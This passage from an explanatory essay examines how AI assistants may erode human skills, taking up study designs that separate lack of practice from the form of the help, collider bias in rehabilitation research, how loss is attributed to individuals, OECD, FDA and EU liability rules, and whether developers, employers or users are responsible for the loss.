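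| Too little practice | Radiologists who read equally few scans by themselves, but had no AI | They kept their skill |
| The form of the help | Radiologists with an equally accurate AI that helps in another way and leaves them as much to do | Their scores fell just as far |

If different cases, ageing or ordinary fatigue explained the radiologists' decline in performance, the AI would not be responsible. The AI could have caused a brief reaction or a lapse in effort, but neither would mean that they had lost skill. It could have caused a real loss of skill by reducing their practice or through the form of its help.

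The comparisons are valid only if the people are otherwise alike. Margondai and colleagues cite a study in which habitual GPS users' spatial memory declined more steeply over three years. Everyone in the study aged three years, so ageing alone is a poor explanation for the difference. But people whose sense of direction was already failing may have relied on GPS more. Only random assignment would reliably rule that out.

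### Separating lack of practice from too much guidance

Lack of practice and too much guidance are hard to tell apart because an assistant usually causes both. The hospital could separate their effects by randomly dividing its radiologists into three groups for six months. One group reads scans with the AI, another reads the same number without it, and the third does other work and reads none. Everyone starts at 80% and takes an unaided test at the end. The invented scores below show five possible results.

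| Result | No practice | Assisted practice | Unaided practice | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 80% | 80% | Working with the AI preserved the skill |
| B | 70% | 76% | 80% | Working with the AI preserved part of the skill |
| C | 70% | 70% | 80% | Working with the AI was no better than not practising |
| D | 70% | 62% | 80% | The help did harm beyond the lost practice |
| E | 70% | 70% | 70% | Something other than the AI lowered everyone's score |

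Lack of practice is enough to explain the loss in result C, but it can't explain result D, where people who worked with the AI did worse than people who did no reading at all. The people who worked with the AI may have learned to look only where it put a mark. But they were also the only group to lose a tool just before the test, so the hospital should test everyone again later before blaming the AI's guidance.

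Result B could mean that the AI left the radiologists with less to do, or that it made the work they still did less useful as practice. A fourth group could settle this. If radiologists with the AI made about half of the judgements themselves, the fourth group would read half as many scans, all without help. A score of 76% in that group would suggest that lack of practice explains the loss, while a score of 80% would suggest that the form of the help does.

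If individual scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the hospital would need nearly 100 radiologists in each group for this design to have an 80% chance of detecting the four-point gap in result B. The hospital also can't easily keep radiologists away from scans for six months. Radiologists returning from long leave could serve as a rough substitute, though they may differ from their colleagues in other ways.

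The twelve-week chess study came fairly close to this design. Its findings resemble result B, because players with the help button improved less than players with alerts alone but more than students outside the study. However, the researchers didn't assign the outside students at random, and no group practised on the platform without AI.

### What to hold constant

Researchers often adjust their results for differences between people, and adjusting for the wrong thing can hide the effect they are looking for. A causal diagram, which has an arrow from each cause to its effects, helps them choose. In *A structural causal model for robot-assisted upper-limb neurorehabilitation*, Balasubramanian draws one for robots that help stroke patients move their arms. No arrow runs straight from the robot's assistance to recovery. Assistance acts through three main routes:

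- assistance → challenge → motivation → effort → recovery
- assistance → motivation → effort → recovery
- assistance → sensory feedback → recovery

Balasubramanian attributes slacking to the route through challenge. The other two routes can work in the opposite direction. Assistance can raise motivation directly, and it can move the arm farther or faster than the patient could alone, which sends more sensory signals to the brain. The sensory route is still a hypothesis.

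The diagram alone therefore can't show whether assistance helps or harms overall. Balasubramanian and colleagues pooled the few studies that had isolated the effect of assistance and found that assisted patients did about 0.4 standard deviations better. But the studies included only about 300 people, and the results varied between studies. By contrast, Balasubramanian cites an analysis by Casadio and Sanguineti in which patients who slacked more recovered less.

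Suppose that every 10 units of effort add 2 points of recovery. Patients without a robot put in 80 units and gain 16 points. Patients with a robot put in 50 units and gain 11 points, 10 from effort and 1 from the extra sensory feedback. The robot therefore reduces recovery by 5 points. But if a researcher adjusts for effort, and so compares patients who tried equally hard, the robot appears to add 1 point, because the comparison excludes the harm it did by reducing effort.

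Even that 1 point could be wrong. A patient who works hard despite plenty of assistance is probably unusually determined and may also exercise more at home. Comparing patients with equal effort would then attribute the effects of their determination to the robot. This is *collider bias*, which can arise when researchers hold constant something that has two or more causes, such as effort, which depends here on both assistance and determination.

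Barcaui's study of business students has the same problem. Adjusting their scores for study time is reasonable if the question is whether ChatGPT did any harm apart from shortening study. But it gives the wrong figure for a university that wants to know the effect of allowing ChatGPT, because it removes the effect of studying less, which may be most of the total.

Effort can also distort the measurement of assistance itself. Balasubramanian defines the amount of assistance as

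a = ‖f‖ / ‖h + f‖

where f is the robot's force and h is the patient's. If each supplies 30 newtons in the same direction, a is 0.5. If the patient slacks to 10 newtons and the robot makes up the difference with 50, a rises to 0.83, although nobody has changed the robot's settings. A high value may therefore be a result of slacking as well as a cause. It is safer to compare patients by the setting the researchers assigned them. In the same way, researchers should compare people who were offered a chatbot with people who weren't, instead of comparing heavy users with light ones.

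The diagram seems to be missing an arrow from impairment to assistance, since Balasubramanian writes that therapists will take a patient's impairment into account when they plan the therapy. If therapists give the most help to the patients with the worst impairments, those patients may recover less because of their impairments alone. So in a study without random assignment, researchers should adjust for impairment at the start, but not for effort during the therapy if they want the total effect of assistance.

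### From a group to one person

Even a perfect trial gives an average, which may not describe anyone in the group. Yao summarises a three-month experiment by Autor and colleagues with practising patent lawyers. On a later task without AI, junior lawyers who had used AI did no better on average than those who hadn't, but more of them did either poorly or well. Autor and colleagues think that AI sped up learning for some juniors and replaced it for others. The trial can't show which juniors were in which group, because nobody knows how each of them would have done on the later task if they hadn't used AI before it.

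A trial can still help estimate the probability that an assistant caused one person's loss. Suppose that 10% of workers without an assistant fall below a required standard within a year, compared with 25% of workers randomly assigned one. If the assistant never prevents a failure, it caused 15 of every 25 failures among its users. The chance that it caused any particular user's failure is therefore 60%, unless something else is known about that person. If it does prevent some failures, it caused more than 15 of every 25.

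The odds that AI caused a single error can be much lower. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all colonoscopy patients have an adenoma, and that AI caused the whole of the disputed fall in Poland's adenoma detection rate from 28.4% to 22.4%. Among 1,000 patients examined without AI, doctors would have missed adenomas in 216 before AI was introduced and in 276 afterwards. AI would account for 60 of those 276 patients, or about 22%, and doctors would have missed adenomas in the other 216 anyway.

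Individual records can improve on these odds. If a doctor took several unaided tests before and after starting to use an AI, the results would show when the decline began and whether it affected the skill involved in the error. They still wouldn't show how the doctor would have done without the AI.

### Whether the rules require a fault

A person harmed by someone's lost skill may want the harm recorded or compensated. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out the OECD's definition of an AI incident. The FDA requires companies and hospitals to report certain harms from medical devices, and the *Directive on liability for defective products* (European Parliament and Council, 2024) covers compensation. None of the three is limited to malfunctions.

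| Rule | Fault or defect needed? | Discrete event needed? | Harm that counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD definition | No, ordinary use is enough | No, a "circumstance" is enough | Harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment |
| US device reporting | Not for a death or serious injury | Yes | Death or serious injury |
| EU directive | A defect, but no fault by the maker | No | Death, personal injury, or damage to property or private data |

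None of these lists of harms includes the loss of a skill. Under the OECD definition, the radiologists' decline would clearly become an incident only once it led to a harm such as a patient's injury. Before that, it could count as an "AI hazard", a circumstance that could plausibly lead to such harm. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) also defines incidents by their effects, but it defines them as events, so it fits a gradual decline less well than the OECD definition does.

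The OECD's proposed reporting form could hide the cause even after an injury. Perset and colleagues list ways an AI system can be linked to an incident, including operator error, where the system may work as intended but the operator lacks skill. A hospital could honestly choose that option for a radiologist who had lost the skill by using the AI, and the injury would then be recorded as the radiologist's error. The option for overreliance doesn't fit well either, because it describes someone who depends too much on the AI at the time, not someone who makes a mistake while the AI is off.

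In the United States, a manufacturer must report a death or serious injury within 30 days of learning that its device may have caused or contributed to it, according to eCFR's *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?* Malfunctions are a separate reason to report. The FDA defines "caused or contributed" broadly enough to include poor design and user error, so a cancer that a doctor misses while the AI is off might qualify if earlier use of the AI was a factor. But the manufacturer must report the case only if it has information that reasonably suggests that link, and one patient's file would rarely contain such information.

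The EU directive on product liability covers software, including AI systems. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, it applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

Under the directive, a product is defective if it isn't as safe as the public is entitled to expect, so an assistant that meets its specification could still be defective. Courts must consider reasonably foreseeable use, which includes predictable lapses in concentration. A warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe. A patient could argue that the maker of a detection system should have foreseen that doctors would stop looking carefully. The directive leaves open whether the public is entitled to expect a tool to preserve its user's skill.

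A worker who lost a skill and then a job would get nothing under the directive, because economic loss alone doesn't count. An injured patient would have a better claim, and the manufacturer couldn't reduce its liability by pointing out that the doctor also made a mistake. The claim would still be hard to prove, because courts presume a defect after an obvious malfunction and here there is none. Courts can also presume a defect or a causal link when proof is excessively difficult, but only if the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. A patient whose best evidence was the 22% in the colonoscopy illustration would struggle to show that.

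Manufacturers also have a defence if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, although EU countries can limit this defence. Each new study of skill loss makes it harder to use.

### Who should answer for the loss

These rules mostly apply once someone has been injured. Preventing the injury requires somebody to take responsibility for the skill itself.

Developers decide what kind of help an assistant gives by default, and one change can affect millions of users. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) argue that developers have neglected the problem. They searched the technical documents for seven families of AI models and found little about loss of skill or addiction. Among roughly 18,000 papers at leading AI conferences in 2025, they found 10 on threats to thinking and mental health, and none on deskilling. They think this is partly because companies have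 little financial incentive to encourage people to use their products less. They suggest training assistants to ask users to reflect from time to time instead of always answering at once.

Keyword searches like these can miss relevant work that uses other terms. For example, Shen and Tamkin's experiment, which came out of an Anthropic programme, was about "skill formation". Chalkidis and Søgaard also present the Polish colonoscopy result as an established effect of AI, although it comes from a before-and-after comparison without randomisation. Still, they are probably right about the incentives.

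A developer usually can't know which skills a user wants to keep, or whether a finished answer replaces practice the user needed. It seems fair to expect developers to test how their default settings affect how well people perform without assistance, publish the results and offer settings that leave more of the work to the user. It would be much harder to hold them responsible for one person's loss of skill when they know nothing about that person's job or habits.

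Employers know more about the job and control how much practice people get. Yao describes research by Beane on the arrival of robotic surgery, which let the senior surgeon control the whole operation from a console. Trainees were needed less, and the usual ways of learning surgery stopped working. The problem was that trainees had too little to do, not that the robot malfunctioned or gave them too much guidance. A hospital can give them more to do by changing its schedule.

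For skill loss at work, the strongest case is usually against the employer, which benefits from the faster work and is the only party that can easily test its staff before and after they start using AI. The main objection is that a firm that pays for unaided practice may lose business to one that doesn't. A minimum requirement for the whole profession could therefore be fairer than leaving the decision to each firm.

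Users decide what to ask for, and professionals often remain legally responsible for the result, as the Finnish accountants were. But people can't act on a loss they haven't noticed, and AI may make it harder to notice. Chalkidis and Søgaard cite a trial by Wiles and colleagues in which almost 1,000 consultants did data science tasks that were new to them. Those with AI did better on the tasks but worse at answering technical questions and identifying the AI's limits, and they were more confident in what it could do.

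How much blame a user deserves depends on what they knew and whether they had a choice. A student who knows the exam will be unaided and still copies every answer from an AI while studying is largely responsible for the result. An accountant is much less responsible if her managers automated the work and never checked whether she could still do it.
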